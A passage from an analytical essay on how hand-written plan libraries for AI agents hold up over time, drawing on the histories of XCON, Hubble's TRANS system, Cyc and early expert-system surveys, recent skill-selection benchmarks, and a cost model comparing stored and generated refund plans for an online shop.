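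DEC paid people to check R1's output as well as its rules. At first, the technical editor for each factory's VAX-11/780 orders served as R1's "supervisor" and checked its diagrams before technicians used them. This gave DEC a steady supply of reported errors, which a library of plans that run without supervision would not have.

An operator with a plan library today would need less specialised training for its staff, because a refund plan in ordinary English doesn't require anyone to learn OPS5. The operator would still need people who know the shop's rules well enough to spot a mistake and have time to check for one.

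### The RIME rewrite

DEC responded to the growing difficulty by rewriting the system again, this time in its own rule language, RIME. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) reports that XCON performed satisfactorily, but that maintaining it was a "nightmare" that led DEC to develop the language. The paper singles out the lack of a proper specification of what each rule was for.

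According to Neumann, RIME addressed this in three ways. Developers assigned each rule to a "problem space" for a subtask, such as assigning power supplies. They could also give a problem space a standard method with a fixed order: propose possible steps, eliminate unsuitable ones, apply one, and evaluate the result. Templates limited the forms a rule could take, so developers could no longer invent their own tricks. A maintainer could then see from a rule's place in the structure what it was supposed to do and roughly when it would run.

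Soloway and colleagues assessed whether XCON-in-RIME, DEC's new version of XCON, would be easier to maintain than the old one. DEC was still writing it in 1987, so they judged its potential rather than comparing years of upkeep. The assessment also wasn't independent, because Bachant, a coauthor, worked at DEC and had published on RIME. It is therefore weak evidence that the rewrite made XCON easier to maintain. The decision to rewrite is better evidence of how bad the maintenance problem had become, because companies don't usually recode thousands of working rules without a pressing reason.

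### Why DEC kept paying

Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives XCON's savings for DEC as $25 million a year, while the Auckland notes report that DEC estimated them at about $40 million. XCON saved money largely by avoiding mistakes. When an order lacked a part, the customer had to wait for it, and customers paid only once their machines worked. Bobrow and colleagues add that XCON's configurations were more consistent than the technical editors', which let DEC tune its factories to more standardised orders. By 1986, according to Middlesex University, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy.

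Bobrow and colleagues report that developing R1 into XCON took more than 50 person-years. At $200,000 per person-year, a generous assumption for the time, 50 person-years would cost $10 million, or 40% of one year's savings on the lower estimate of $25 million. Savings of that size would have paid for 125 people to work full-time on XCON. The savings are probably overstated, because DEC sold computers to AI researchers and benefited from its reputation as a leading user of the technology. But even a fifth of the lower estimate would have paid for 25 people, about twice as many as DEC's group had in its first year.

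Bobrow and colleagues reached the same conclusion without the arithmetic, calling maintenance costs high "but very worthwhile". The project was in more danger when it was small. DEC almost cancelled R1 three times because people had expected it to be an expert from the start and the prototype kept making mistakes. Upkeep was a much bigger burden later, when the system's place in the company was secure.

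XCON therefore supports the first premise of the argument for erosion, that upkeep rises with size and change, but it also shows that rising upkeep isn't enough to cause erosion. An operator has a reason to drop an expensive library only when something else can do the work for less. DEC's alternatives were its technical editors, who had been a bottleneck, and conventional software, which had failed three times. XCON's history doesn't show what DEC would have done if a language model could have configured a VAX for a few dollars. The system's end provides little further evidence because it is far less well documented than its growth. Published rule counts stop in 1988, and it is unclear when and why DEC retired XCON.

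### The Hubble Space Telescope's rule base

XCON was unusually large, but a system with fewer than 1,000 rules had the same trouble. The Transformation system, or TRANS, turned astronomers' proposals for using the Hubble Space Telescope into detailed observing plans. It put the exposures in order, grouped those that could share a telescope position, and inserted extra ones where an instrument needed them. Like XCON, it was written in OPS5.

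Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) report in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* that TRANS went into operation in December 1985. Eight months later, its main developer handed it over to a colleague who had worked on it very little. The new maintainer could identify the rules for grouping exposures because they were in the same file, but could not tell what else a change to one of them might affect.

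Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed measuring how tightly the rules in a rule base depend on each other. One rule "feeds" another if its action can create a fact that matches one of the other's conditions. A rule base with *n* rules has at most *n*² such links, so they proposed measuring the density of links, which is the actual number divided by *n*². With 1,000 rules and a density of 1%, each rule feeds 10 others on average, and a careful reviewer would have to consider all 10 before approving a change. With 2,000 rules at the same density, that would rise to 20. In this way, the work needed for a single change could grow with the size of the library, although Lindenmayer and colleagues had not yet built the tool or measured the density for TRANS.

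Gerb, who worked on both versions of the system, called it "hopeless" to predict which rule would run next by the time TRANS had almost 1,000 rules and more than 100,000 lines of code. OPS5 also had no convenient way to write "or" inside a rule, so a requirement with five parts, each of which could be met in any of four ways, would have needed 4⁵ = 1,024 rules. Developers coped by copying and pasting, so a single typing error could end up in dozens of places. Some improvements took 10 times as long as planned.

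In autumn 1988 the developers began rewriting TRANS in Lisp. They still wrote the rules by hand, but within each phase the rules now ran in file order, so a maintainer could read them from top to bottom. Gerb reports that changes then took far less time, that the team added features which would have caused major problems in the old version, and that people outside the team could sometimes work out what the rules did. He gives no measurements, and Lisp had other advantages, such as reusable functions and better text handling, but the result fits Rao and Georgeff's report on the air-combat simulation. A refund plan's steps also run in a stated order, so changing a plan library should take less work per change than changing XCON did, unless the plans call each other or one takes over when another fails.

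The rewrite also kept TRANS in use for many years. *A Rule-Based Shell to Hierarchically Organize HST Observations*, a later paper by Bose and Gerb, describes it as still in use, with new tools for the rules that group exposures. Slides from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center (2004) include a September 2002 diagram of Hubble's ground system that still shows TRANS, almost 17 years after it went into operation.

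## Requests that no stored plan fits

A library holds plans only for requests that somebody foresaw, however well people maintain it. The second premise of the argument for erosion is that unforeseen requests keep arriving. If an agent recognises such a request, it can pass it to an employee, which takes up staff time. Otherwise it will run whichever plan seems closest, and the shop may then pay the wrong amount or refuse a refund it owes.

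### Brittleness

Brittleness is abrupt failure on cases that a system's builders did not anticipate. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, called brittleness and the labour of building the software two of the major limitations of large software, and gave expert systems as their example.

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) explains the problem by comparing an expert system's competence to a high plateau that ends in a steep drop. People's competence also falls off, but their plateau is much wider and the slope at its edge is gentler, because they have more general knowledge beneath the specialised kind. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on experience with the same manufacturer's other products, and finally on turning the thing off and on or hitting it. An expert system of the 1980s had only the specialised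 knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a skin disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots, because it has rules about spots but none for checking whether the patient is alive.

In their more realistic example, somebody in a factory accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realise that the machine can still work on large parts, but small ones might fall through the hole. A typical scheduling program describes the machine at one fixed level of detail, and if that level doesn't include the plate, the program cannot work out which jobs are still possible.

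Such a program also cannot detect when a case falls outside its knowledge. A rule's condition lists the facts its author thought to check and leaves out whatever the author took for granted. Bobrow and colleagues observe that expert systems often don't specify the limits of their knowledge. Mycin, a medical expert system, linked symptoms to diseases but had no model of how a disease causes symptoms, so it could not detect that a diagnosis made no physical sense.

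The shop's refund plan has the same weakness. If the courier's drivers go on strike for three weeks, the 14-day limit will pass, and the agent will tell customers who posted their parcels on time that their requests have lapsed. The plan's condition is true in each case and every step runs correctly, so nothing in the agent's log looks like an error.

R1 had this problem in its first year at DEC, when wrong or missing rules probably affected about one order in six. The system, also called XCON, improved, and by 1986 it configured more than 97% of the orders for DEC's VAX-11 computers, according to Bobrow and colleagues.

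Karp and Wilkins (1989), in *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems*, report that people often dismissed first-generation systems, including R1, as inherently unable to handle novel cases or to degrade gradually. A decade later, Friedrich and Stumptner, in *Consistency-Based Configuration*, still described XCON as brittle. They attribute this more to maintenance than to unusual orders, complaining that even a simple constraint had to be spread over several rules. XCON's 97% suggests that years of work can make brittleness rare in a narrow task. However, DEC's customers chose from the company's list of parts, which limited how unusual an order could be, whereas someone writing to a shop about a refund can bring up anything.

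### Cyc

Lenat's remedy was to give programs the general knowledge that makes people's mistakes less severe. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense facts by hand, such as "water flows downhill" and "living things get diseases".

The idea came partly from the failure of Lenat's earlier programs. One of them, AM, applied a few hundred rules of thumb to about 100 simple mathematical concepts. It produced hundreds of surprising results before it ran out of new ones, and Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed the small stock of knowledge it started with. They concluded that a program must know a great deal before it can learn quickly, so people would have to enter the first large batch of knowledge themselves. They thought the program could then learn by reading, and eventually by doing its own research.

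They thought this was feasible because common sense seemed to be finite. One estimate was 900,000 "frames" (records about single concepts), based on 30,000 articles with 30 frames each. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky assumed that a person forms four long-term memories an hour until adulthood, or about 800,000 in total. Lenat and Feigenbaum forecast that entering just under a million frames would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade.

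Cyc eventually took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, ten times the forecast labour and four times the forecast cost. It grew to about 30 million assertions, which can't be compared directly with the original figure of a million frames because a frame can hold many assertions. Cyc never became able to teach itself by reading, and its known commercial uses rely on standard expert-system methods.

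Cyc is a warning to anyone who expects to write every missing plan eventually, though a shop's refunds are a far smaller subject than the common sense Cyc tried to encode. In 1986, Bobrow and colleagues advised developers to avoid tasks that depend heavily on common sense, which they called a "tar pit". An operator can follow that advice by limiting a plan library to a narrow job and sending all other requests to staff.

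Language models have since acquired much of the knowledge that Cyc's builders wanted to write down, by training on text and without the hand-made start that Lenat and Feigenbaum thought necessary. The model in the shop's agent can easily infer that a strike excuses a late parcel. A strict library doesn't let the model use that knowledge to write a new plan, but the model can still use it to choose among existing plans and to detect when none fits.

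### How much a library covers

A formula makes the idea of coverage exact. If requests of kind *i* make up a fraction *f*ᵢ of the total, the coverage of a library *L* is

C(L) = the sum of *f*ᵢ over every kind *i* for which L holds a suitable plan.

This measure weights each kind of request by how often it arrives, so a library with plans for only 1% of the kinds can cover more than half of the requests. It also counts only requests that have a suitable plan. An operator can easily count how often some plan's condition was true, but that count overstates coverage because it includes requests for which the plan gives the wrong result, such as those from customers affected by the strike.

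Suppose the shop receives 100,000 refund requests a year, of 10,000 different kinds, and assume that frequency falls as 1/rank, so the second most common kind arrives half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. If the shop writes one plan for each kind, starting with the most common, *n* plans cover H(n)/H(10,000) of all requests, where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The table compares this coverage with the coverage when frequency falls more steeply, as 1/rank².

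| Plans | Coverage if frequency falls as 1/rank | Yearly requests served by the last plan added | Coverage if frequency falls as 1/rank² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 1,022 | 94% |
| 100 | 53% | 102 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 10 | 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 93% | 2 | over 99.9% |

Under the 1/rank assumption, each doubling of the library adds about 7 percentage points of coverage. Going from 53% to 60% takes the shop 100 more plans, but the last 7 points take 5,000, most of which would serve one customer a year. Few operators would write and check a plan for one customer, so some requests will always be uncovered, whatever the consequences. If frequency instead falls as 1/rank², 100 plans cover almost every request. An operator can check which case is closer by sorting a year of old requests into kinds and counting them, though this will miss kinds that have not yet arrived.

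Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competent work on many narrow tasks, and that as many again would handle most of the rare cases. XCON's record partly supports them. If request frequency falls as 1/rank, covering 97% of requests would take about 7,500 separate plans, while XCON had about 3,500 rules in 1986. But XCON chained its rules together, so it could combine the same rules in different ways to handle a huge variety of orders.

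A shop can also raise coverage by loosening a plan's condition, for example by raising the refund limit from 30 days to 60. This takes almost no work, but the plan may then apply to requests that its steps handle badly.

### Combinations that nobody checked

An agent can also combine plans if a step in one plan is a goal that has its own plans. The shop could split "settle a refund request" into "get the item back" and "return the money". If each of these goals has two plans (post the item or have a courier collect it; refund the card or give store credit), those four small plans give four ways to settle a refund. With more levels, the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of plans.

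In a four-level tree where every goal has two plans and every plan above the lowest level has two subgoals, each level has four times as many plans as the one above it. The library therefore holds 2 + 8 + 32 + 128 = 170 plans. The successful courses of action can be counted from the bottom level, where the agent can reach each goal in 2 ways. One level up, the agent can complete both subgoals of a plan in 2 × 2 = 4 ways, and each goal has two plans, so the agent can reach it in 8 ways. It can reach each goal at the next level in 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 ways, and the top goal in 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 ways.

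A reviewer who spent half an hour on each plan could read all 170 in 85 hours, or about two working weeks. Reading all 32,768 courses of action at the same speed would take about eight working years. A fifth level would bring the library to 682 plans and more than two billion courses of action. These counts assume that every plan works the first time. Retries would add many more courses of action, as they did in Winikoff and Cranefield's toy example.

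Most of these combinations are probably harmless. How the parcel gets back to the warehouse usually doesn't affect how the shop pays. If a reviewer can show that two subgoals never affect each other, checking their plans separately is enough. A reviewer could also check only pairs of plans, although 170 plans make 14,365 pairs.

Two plans can affect each other through facts that neither plan's author considered, as when the agent changes a delivery address and then resends a parcel to it. Lenat and Feigenbaum saw a related obstacle to joining expert systems. Each system simplified the world to suit its own task, and the simplifications clashed when somebody tried to connect the systems. This could happen in the shop if the refund team counts an order as delivered when the customer signs for it, while the delivery team does so when the courier scans it. An agent that combined their plans could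 start the 30-day limit on the wrong day.

An operator therefore has to choose between coverage and thorough checking. It can keep plans separate so that a person reads every course of action from start to finish, but it would then need up to 32,768 plans to match the four-level tree. Or it can let 170 plans combine, in which case nobody will have read most of what the agent might do.

### Choosing from a large library

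A larger library also gives the agent more chances to pick the wrong plan. Most of the evidence comes from skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, that a language-model agent can load for a particular kind of task. Because a model interprets the skill, it constrains the agent less than a plan run by ordinary code. But choosing a skill is much like choosing a plan, since both require finding the right entry among many descriptions.

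The most alarming result is from January 2026. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, models from 2024, a list of artificial skills and a request that matched one of them. Accuracy was above 90% with up to 20 skills and about 20% with 200. Li fitted the results with the curve

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ),

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how sharply it falls. The estimate of κ was about 92 skills for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o.

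Accuracy depended on how similar the skills were as well as how many there were. Both models chose correctly every time from a list of 20 clearly different skills. Adding one similar skill for each original, such as computing an average alongside computing a sum, cut accuracy by 7 to 30%. The full set of 200 skills contained five variants in each of 40 categories, so the larger libraries also had many more near-duplicates. Longer instructions made no clear difference.

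Later models did much better. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in July on real skill documents, with up to 50,000 irrelevant ones mixed in. Each choice was scored from 0 to 1 with F1, a measure that penalises both missing a needed skill and picking an unneeded one. A lasting fall of at least 0.10 began at about 26 irrelevant skills for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 55 for GPT-5.5 and 195 for Claude Opus 4.7. The DeepSeek model failed almost completely at about 6,400. The other two had not done so at 50,000, but by then Opus 4.7 missed every relevant skill in 40% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 60%.

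In August, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *SKILL-USE*, where agents worked on real files with 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills installed. Performance fell as the number of skills rose from 1 to 10, especially for weaker models, and then barely changed. The agents seldom chose the wrong skill and usually worked without opening any.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Han and colleagues stopped at 30 skills, below the point where Zhu and colleagues saw the stronger models degrade. Li's models had to answer with a single choice from one long list, while Zhu and colleagues let theirs search the library and read whole documents before deciding. Li's library was also full of close variants, and similarity hurt the newer models too. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 when 50 irrelevant skills were unrelated to the task and 0.59 when they closely resembled the right one. *Dynamic Agent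 Skills* (2026), a different Li's survey of 124 papers, also concludes that selection from one undivided list can get worse as a library grows.

Hierarchical routing, in which the model first picks a group of skills and then a skill from that group, reduces the problem. In Li's tests on libraries of 60 to 120 skills, it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. Some of the original errors may have been harmless, because skills in the same group were near-synonyms, such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total".

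When a model routes a request, a mistake in the first choice usually rules out the right answer in the second. If the shop sorted 1,000 plans into 32 groups of about 32, and the model made each choice with 95% accuracy, it would find the right plan about 90% of the time. Ordinary code can often do the first step better. For a refund, it can look up the order's date, price and delivery status and discard every plan whose condition is false, as BDI programs do, leaving the model only a few to choose from. This doesn't help with facts that appear only in the customer's message.

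Choosing the right plan from a refund library is hard because the plans are so alike, and most plans added to extend coverage will be variants of existing ones. Suppose the model picks the right plan, when one exists, 99% of the time from 100 plans and 90% of the time from 1,000. In the 1/rank example, the agent would handle 52% of requests correctly with the smaller library and 69% with the larger one. But the share of requests for which a suitable plan exists and the agent misses it would rise from 0.5% to almost 8%. The danger depends on whether the agent then runs another plan or asks for help.

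### When "no plan fits" is the right answer

Defenders of strict libraries can reply that gaps in coverage are part of the design. An agent that reports "no plan fits" has found a case that nobody prepared for, and a person should probably look at it. On this view, an agent whose library covers 76% of requests and that sends the rest to staff is safer than one that attempts every request. A general-purpose model is likely to attempt them all unless something stops it.

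The reply is sound only if the agent recognises these cases. Each plan's condition must be false wherever its steps would go wrong, which brings back the trouble with unstated limits. The agent also needs the information that would reveal the problem, since it can't make an exception for the strike if nobody has told it about the strike. The model must then decline when a plan looks almost right, and a person must be available to take the case.

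Evidence is mixed on whether models decline to use a skill when none fits. Zhu and colleagues found that most models did well on requests for which no skill was suitable, even with related skills in the library. Han and colleagues used 53 tasks that touched on a skill's subject but didn't need it, and found that models that used skills well were, if anything, worse at avoiding unnecessary ones. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 accounted for most of the unnecessary uses. Zhu and colleagues asked models only to make a choice, while the agents in Han and colleagues' test were working on a task and may have opened a skill just in case. Opening the wrong refund plan does no harm if code then checks the plan's condition and blocks it from running.

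If 24% of the shop's 100,000 requests have no suitable plan, and the agent declines 95% of those, it still runs an unsuitable plan about 1,200 times a year. Better coverage leaves fewer such requests, but it also adds near-duplicate plans that make the remaining requests harder to recognise.

The agent must also be able to abandon a plan partway through, since the strike may begin after the customer has posted the parcel. One solution is to let the model watch each step, with the single added power to stop and call a member of staff. The model could then use common sense to notice problems, but it could not improvise. A hostile message could cause a needless stop, but not a payment. The library would remain strict, because a person would still handle everything outside the approved plans.

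In a mixed system, by contrast, a model that decides no stored plan fits writes its own, even if it has overlooked a checked plan that does fit. This oversight was the most common selection error in Han and colleagues' larger libraries, and its frequency depended heavily on the software around the model. GLM-5.1 opened the relevant skill in 32% of tasks when it ran inside Anthropic's Claude Code and in 71% when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex. An operator that switched from Codex to Claude Code could therefore halve its agent's use of checked plans without meaning to relax any controls. This is less likely with stronger models. GPT-5.5 opened the relevant skill about 97% of the time in both, so a more capable model can also increase the use of a library that its operator already has.

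## Why most early expert systems fell out of use

DEC kept paying for XCON because it saved far more than it cost. Most other expert systems of the period fell out of use sooner, usually for reasons other than cost or poor results.

### The systems in a 1987 catalogue

In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) followed up the first wave of commercial expert systems, built in the early and mid-1980s. Gill used the telephone to trace an important subset of the systems listed in a 1987 catalogue, and collected detailed information on each one. Between 1987 and 1992, companies abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, while about a third continued to thrive.

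If the rate of loss was constant, about 20% of the remaining systems disappeared each year (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and half were gone in just over three years.

Gill concluded that these systems fell out of use so soon mainly for managerial reasons, not because they failed to meet technical or economic goals. Users did not accept the system, its developers left, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed.

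Gill (1996), in *Expert Systems Usage*, examined user acceptance more closely, using data on systems from the same period. Research on job design suggests that people will keep using a system if it gives them more control over a task or makes the task less routine. Gill's data fit that prediction, so a system that gave good advice could still fail because it made someone's job duller. User acceptance matters less for an agent that settles refunds itself, because no employee has to choose to consult it. The other three causes apply to a plan library with little change.

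Explanations of why a system fell out of use deserve some caution, because a developer would rather blame management than the rules. *AI memories*, a blog post by someone who worked with AI vendors in the 1980s, puts more weight on technical problems, starting with the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules. The two explanations overlap, because losing a developer does much less damage if the next person can easily understand the rules.

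### A successful system that nobody could update

*Death of an expert system*, a case study by Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok (2002), describes a system that failed in almost exactly the way Gill found common. Mary Kay Cosmetics needed packaging that would not react with the product, since a bad match could discolour the product or let it seep through the container. A team from marketing, product formulation, engineering and other departments chose the packaging in meetings over six weeks or more, and often had to start again.

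Graduate students at the University of North Texas built an expert system for the team, first as a free class project and then with $11,000 from the company. One team member had expected it to need about 500 rules, but it needed just over 40. It shortened the process by about four weeks, and nobody reported a design flaw in any package developed with it. The company had intended it only to support the team's decisions, but the team was soon meeting just to approve its recommendations.

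The director of package design, who operated the system and had championed it, then left the company. Mary Kay had not trained anyone to maintain the system, had ended its relationship with the university, and had barely involved its own IT department. When the team needed new rules, nobody could add them, so the team stopped using the system and went back to its old way of working.

Mary Kay's problem was that maintaining the system was nobody's job. Rising upkeep costs, the first premise of the argument for erosion, were not the cause. Even if half of the rules had needed changing every year, as at DEC, that would have been about 20 changes, which one trained person could probably have made in a week or two.

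Vedder and colleagues consider the loss of a champion the deeper cause, but studies disagree about how much support from managers matters. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002) summarise several of these studies in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*. Guimaraes, Yoon and Clevenson studied 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont and did not find that managerial support contributed to success. Duchessi and O'Keefe compared three successes with three failures and found that it did. Most of the DuPont systems were very small and had a single developer. This may explain the difference, because such a system needs little from management until its developer leaves.

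### Eight systems at Nokia

Nurminen and colleagues also report what happened to eight expert systems they had helped develop at Nokia. They chose these eight as the most influential and widely used of the group's applications. Work on all of them began between 1986 and 1990.

| System | Task | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing industrial plants | Continued by an independent company |
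| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Only the graphical interface survived |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Passed to another company, possibly still in use |
| CabCon | Configuring cables | Trial use ended in 1996 |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Regular use ended around 1997 |
| DMG | Diagnosing faults in radio links | Regular use ended around 1992 |
| DXLib | Managing technical documents | Still in use |
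| MATIAS | Analysing farm-loan applications | Possibly still in use |

DXCON fits Gill's findings. Nokia used it to configure several hundred deliveries, even though some operations took half an hour. The company stopped using it when fixed telephone exchanges became less important to its business, so better rules would not have kept it in use.

CabCon and RFT had technical problems. CabCon's rules could not produce enough different designs for the wide range of cables customers needed. This is the coverage problem, and it helped to end CabCon's use. Users also found its suggestions awkward to correct by hand. RFT was meant to collect experienced engineers' design rules so that less experienced colleagues could use them. A prototype was fairly easy to build, but the rules proved hard to keep up to date. Automated design was also too rigid, because engineers change their goals as they work.

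In two cases, users preferred to do the work themselves with a better tool. RFT's rules disappeared, but engineers kept the interface that let them edit circuit diagrams directly. Nokia Planner could schedule a project automatically, yet most users moved the activities around by hand because doing so gave them more flexibility. People, as well as more capable software, can therefore take over the work of a hand-written library.

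### Decline without a better rival

All this is weak evidence that capability pressure will erode hand-written libraries, though it does make them look fragile. Mary Kay's team went back to the slow process that its expert system had improved, rather than replacing the system with something more capable.

Many of the companies in Gill's survey gave up expert systems that had met their economic goals, which also counts against the fifth premise, that operators choose whatever costs less. Operators of AI agents could similarly overlook the savings from replacing stored plans with runtime generation, at least for a while.

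Someone who expects erosion can reply that no general substitute for an expert system existed in 1990. A company's alternatives were its own staff and conventional software, and neither improved dramatically between 1987 and 1992. Gill was therefore very unlikely to find much capability pressure, even if it would have a strong effect today.

The reply is correct, and a simple model shows how much it leaves open. Suppose that neglect removes libraries at a rate *ν* and better rivals remove them at a rate *ρ*. The share that survives for *t* years is then

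S(t) = e^(−(ν + ρ)t).

Gill found that a third of the systems survived after five years, which gives ν + ρ = ln(3)/5, or about 0.22 a year. If ρ was close to zero at the time, almost all of that was neglect in a broad sense, including changed priorities. Adding a ρ of 0.1 today would reduce five-year survival from 33% to 20%, and adding a ρ of 0.5 would reduce it to about 3%. Data from the 1980s cannot show which value is more realistic.

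The model also treats the two causes as independent, which they probably aren't. When nobody could add rules to Mary Kay's system, the team noticed because the system could no longer do its job. In a mixed system, a language model would handle the requests that the plans no longer fit. Customers would still get answers, so the operator might not notice that its library was out of date. But a language model that helps staff update plans could reduce neglect.

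Expert systems did face a better rival in at least one narrow field. In a comment on *AI memories*, a former employee of Smarts, which sold software for diagnosing network failures, recalls competing with rule-based products in the mid-1990s. The commenter says that the best of them could process only a couple of network changes per second, far too few for a real network, and that the products were brittle and "crumbled quickly". This is a competitor's recollection, and it concerns competition for new customers, whereas an operator with a working library has less reason to switch.

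### What the counts leave out

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* gives a much more positive account. It reviewed publications from those years, found records of 440 expert systems in use, and concluded that they had become indispensable for effective management. Ninety-seven percent of the papers it covered had appeared since 1986.

The survey and Gill's study can both be right. A paper that describes a system as operational shows only that it was in use when the paper was written, and few people publish a second paper when their company stops using it. Nurminen and colleagues observe that most published descriptions cover prototypes or systems that have been in use for only a short time. If the 440 reports were spread evenly over 1986 to 1993, and 20% of the remaining systems fell out of use each year after publication, only about 230 would still have been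 running at the end of 1993.

Early evaluations can be misleading for the same reason. *The ZOG Technology Demonstration Project* (Van Matre, Moy and McCann, 1984) assessed an information system on the aircraft carrier USS *Carl Vinson*. The system ran on 28 networked computers and worked with AIRPLAN, an expert system that supported the launch and recovery of aircraft. During the ship's first cruise, in 1983, use of the system grew and most users liked it. Heat, vibration and power fluctuations caused many failures, but the evaluators still recommended that the Navy move to advanced development immediately. A count of successes in 1984 could reasonably have included AIRPLAN, but the subtitle of Sloane's 1991 article, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by the United States Navy*, called its case a failure.

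Surveys of people who build expert systems can miss companies that have abandoned them. *Expert Systems in Production and Operations Management* asked 74 knowledge engineers, the specialists who turn experts' knowledge into rules, about the benefits of such systems and what made them succeed. It described systems their organisations were using at the time. A company that had abandoned expert systems and lost its knowledge engineers would have had nobody to answer the survey.

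Published systems were also a small minority. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an annual review in a Cutter Information Corp. trade newsletter, estimated that several hundred medium-sized to large systems and several thousand smaller ones were in use. It judged the market to be in its best shape for three years, even though 1990 was halfway through the period in which most of Gill's systems disappeared. The newsletter relied heavily on vendors and admitted to a "less than scientific methodology", but companies may have built new systems faster than they dropped old ones, which would explain both findings. For example, if 4,000 systems were in use and companies dropped 20% each year, 800 new ones a year would have kept the total steady.

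Gill's catalogue is biased in more than one direction. Companies usually publicise projects they are proud of, so small, obscure systems may have fared worse than those in the catalogue. But some very valuable systems were secret. *AI memories* describes a United Airlines employee telling a small conference in 1984 that a system for pricing flights brought in more than $100 million a year. The airline then let no one discuss the subject in public for a long time.

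Some catalogue entries may never have been in regular use. The research firm Ovum found that, as recently as mid-1987, the expert systems that banks and other financial companies were said to be using were often only trials. This was changing by the second quarter of 1988, when 19 of the 29 leading banks Ovum contacted had operational systems. In *Expert Systems – A Natural History*, Shadbolt (1989) lists six landmarks of the field and notes that four never got past the prototype stage. A company that ends a trial has decided not to adopt a library, which is different from abandoning one it relied on.

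Other systems disappeared from the counts because they succeeded. Shadbolt complained that once people considered expert systems routine, they stopped crediting the technology and treated its achievements as general progress in computing. According to *AI memories*, the software for running expert systems became what is now called a rules engine. Neuron Data, whose product Mary Kay's system was built on, eventually became part of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac. If a bank moved 50 lending rules from an expert system into its ordinary loan software, a survey could record the expert system as abandoned, even though the bank still applied only rules that people had written and checked.

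### A fair base rate

Gill's figure of about one-third surviving for five years is the best starting point, because it comes from following up a list of systems. As a hypothetical example of how much the biases could matter, suppose 33 of 100 catalogued systems are still thriving after five years. If 20 of the others had only ever been trials, the survival rate among systems in real use would be 33 out of 80, or 41%. If companies had also moved the rules from another 10 into ordinary software, checked rules would have survived in 43 of the 80 cases, or 54%. If unpublicised systems did worse than those in the catalogue, the overall rate would be lower.

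Roughly a quarter to a half of systems therefore seem to have lasted five years. Seven of the eight Nokia systems lasted more than five years, counting CabCon's trial use and RFT's interface. But the researchers chose them for their influence and wide use, so they are a poor guide to how long a typical system lasted.

This base rate covers whole systems from a time when no general substitute existed. It doesn't measure how thoroughly people checked the rules, or how the share of work done by those rules changed while a system was in use. Plan libraries may also suffer less from neglect than Mary Kay's system did. That system was needed only when the company developed or changed a product, whereas an agent that settles refunds every day will produce complaints soon after its plans go out of date, unless a model's improvised responses hide the problem.

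The range is still a useful baseline for judging claims about capability pressure. If half of the strict libraries in use in 2026 have disappeared by 2031, neglect alone could account for the loss, even if better models seem the obvious explanation. The evidence for capability pressure would be stronger if operators replaced libraries that their staff still maintained and used.

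## What stored and generated plans cost an operator

How strongly capability pressure affects a well-maintained library depends mainly on what the operator spends on updating plans, handling requests that no plan fits, running the model and covering the cost of mistakes.

### A cost model

The symbols below describe one year at the online shop. The values are invented, and the 76% coverage comes from the earlier example where request frequency falls as 1/rank.

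| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Requests a year | 100,000 |
| m | Plans in the library | 1,000 |
| c | Coverage | 76% |
| k | Churn | 40% |
| t | Hours needed to change and check one plan | 4 |
| r | Hourly cost of the person who does it | $100 |
| h | Cost of a request that a person handles | $8 |
| g | Cost of generating a plan | $0.50 |
| s | Error rate of stored plans | 0.2% |
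| p | Error rate of generated plans | 2% |
| L | Average loss from a wrong action | varies |

An average plan costs w = k × t × r = $160 a year to maintain, so upkeep for the whole library is mw = $160,000. The yearly cost of each arrangement is then:

- Strict library: mw + (1 − c)Nh + cNsL
- Mixed system: mw + (1 − c)Ng + [cNs + (1 − c)Np]L
- Full runtime generation: Ng + NpL

With a strict library, the shop pays for upkeep and spends $192,000 on staff to handle the 24,000 uncovered requests. The stored plans also produce 152 wrong actions a year. A mixed system generates plans for the uncovered requests instead of using staff, which costs $12,000 and adds 480 wrong actions. Generating every plan costs $50,000 and requires no upkeep, but it produces 2,000 wrong actions.

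| Arrangement | Yearly cost | If L = $50 | If L = $200 | If L = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict library | $352,000 + 152L | $359,600 | $382,400 | $504,000 |
| Mixed system | $172,000 + 632L | $203,600 | $298,400 | $804,000 |
| Full generation | $50,000 + 2,000L | $150,000 | $450,000 | $2,050,000 |

Full generation is cheapest if a wrong action costs less than about $89, the mixed system if it costs between $89 and $375, and the strict library if it costs more. A more reliable model raises both thresholds.

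| Error rate of generated plans | Full generation is cheapest | Mixed system is cheapest | Strict library is cheapest |
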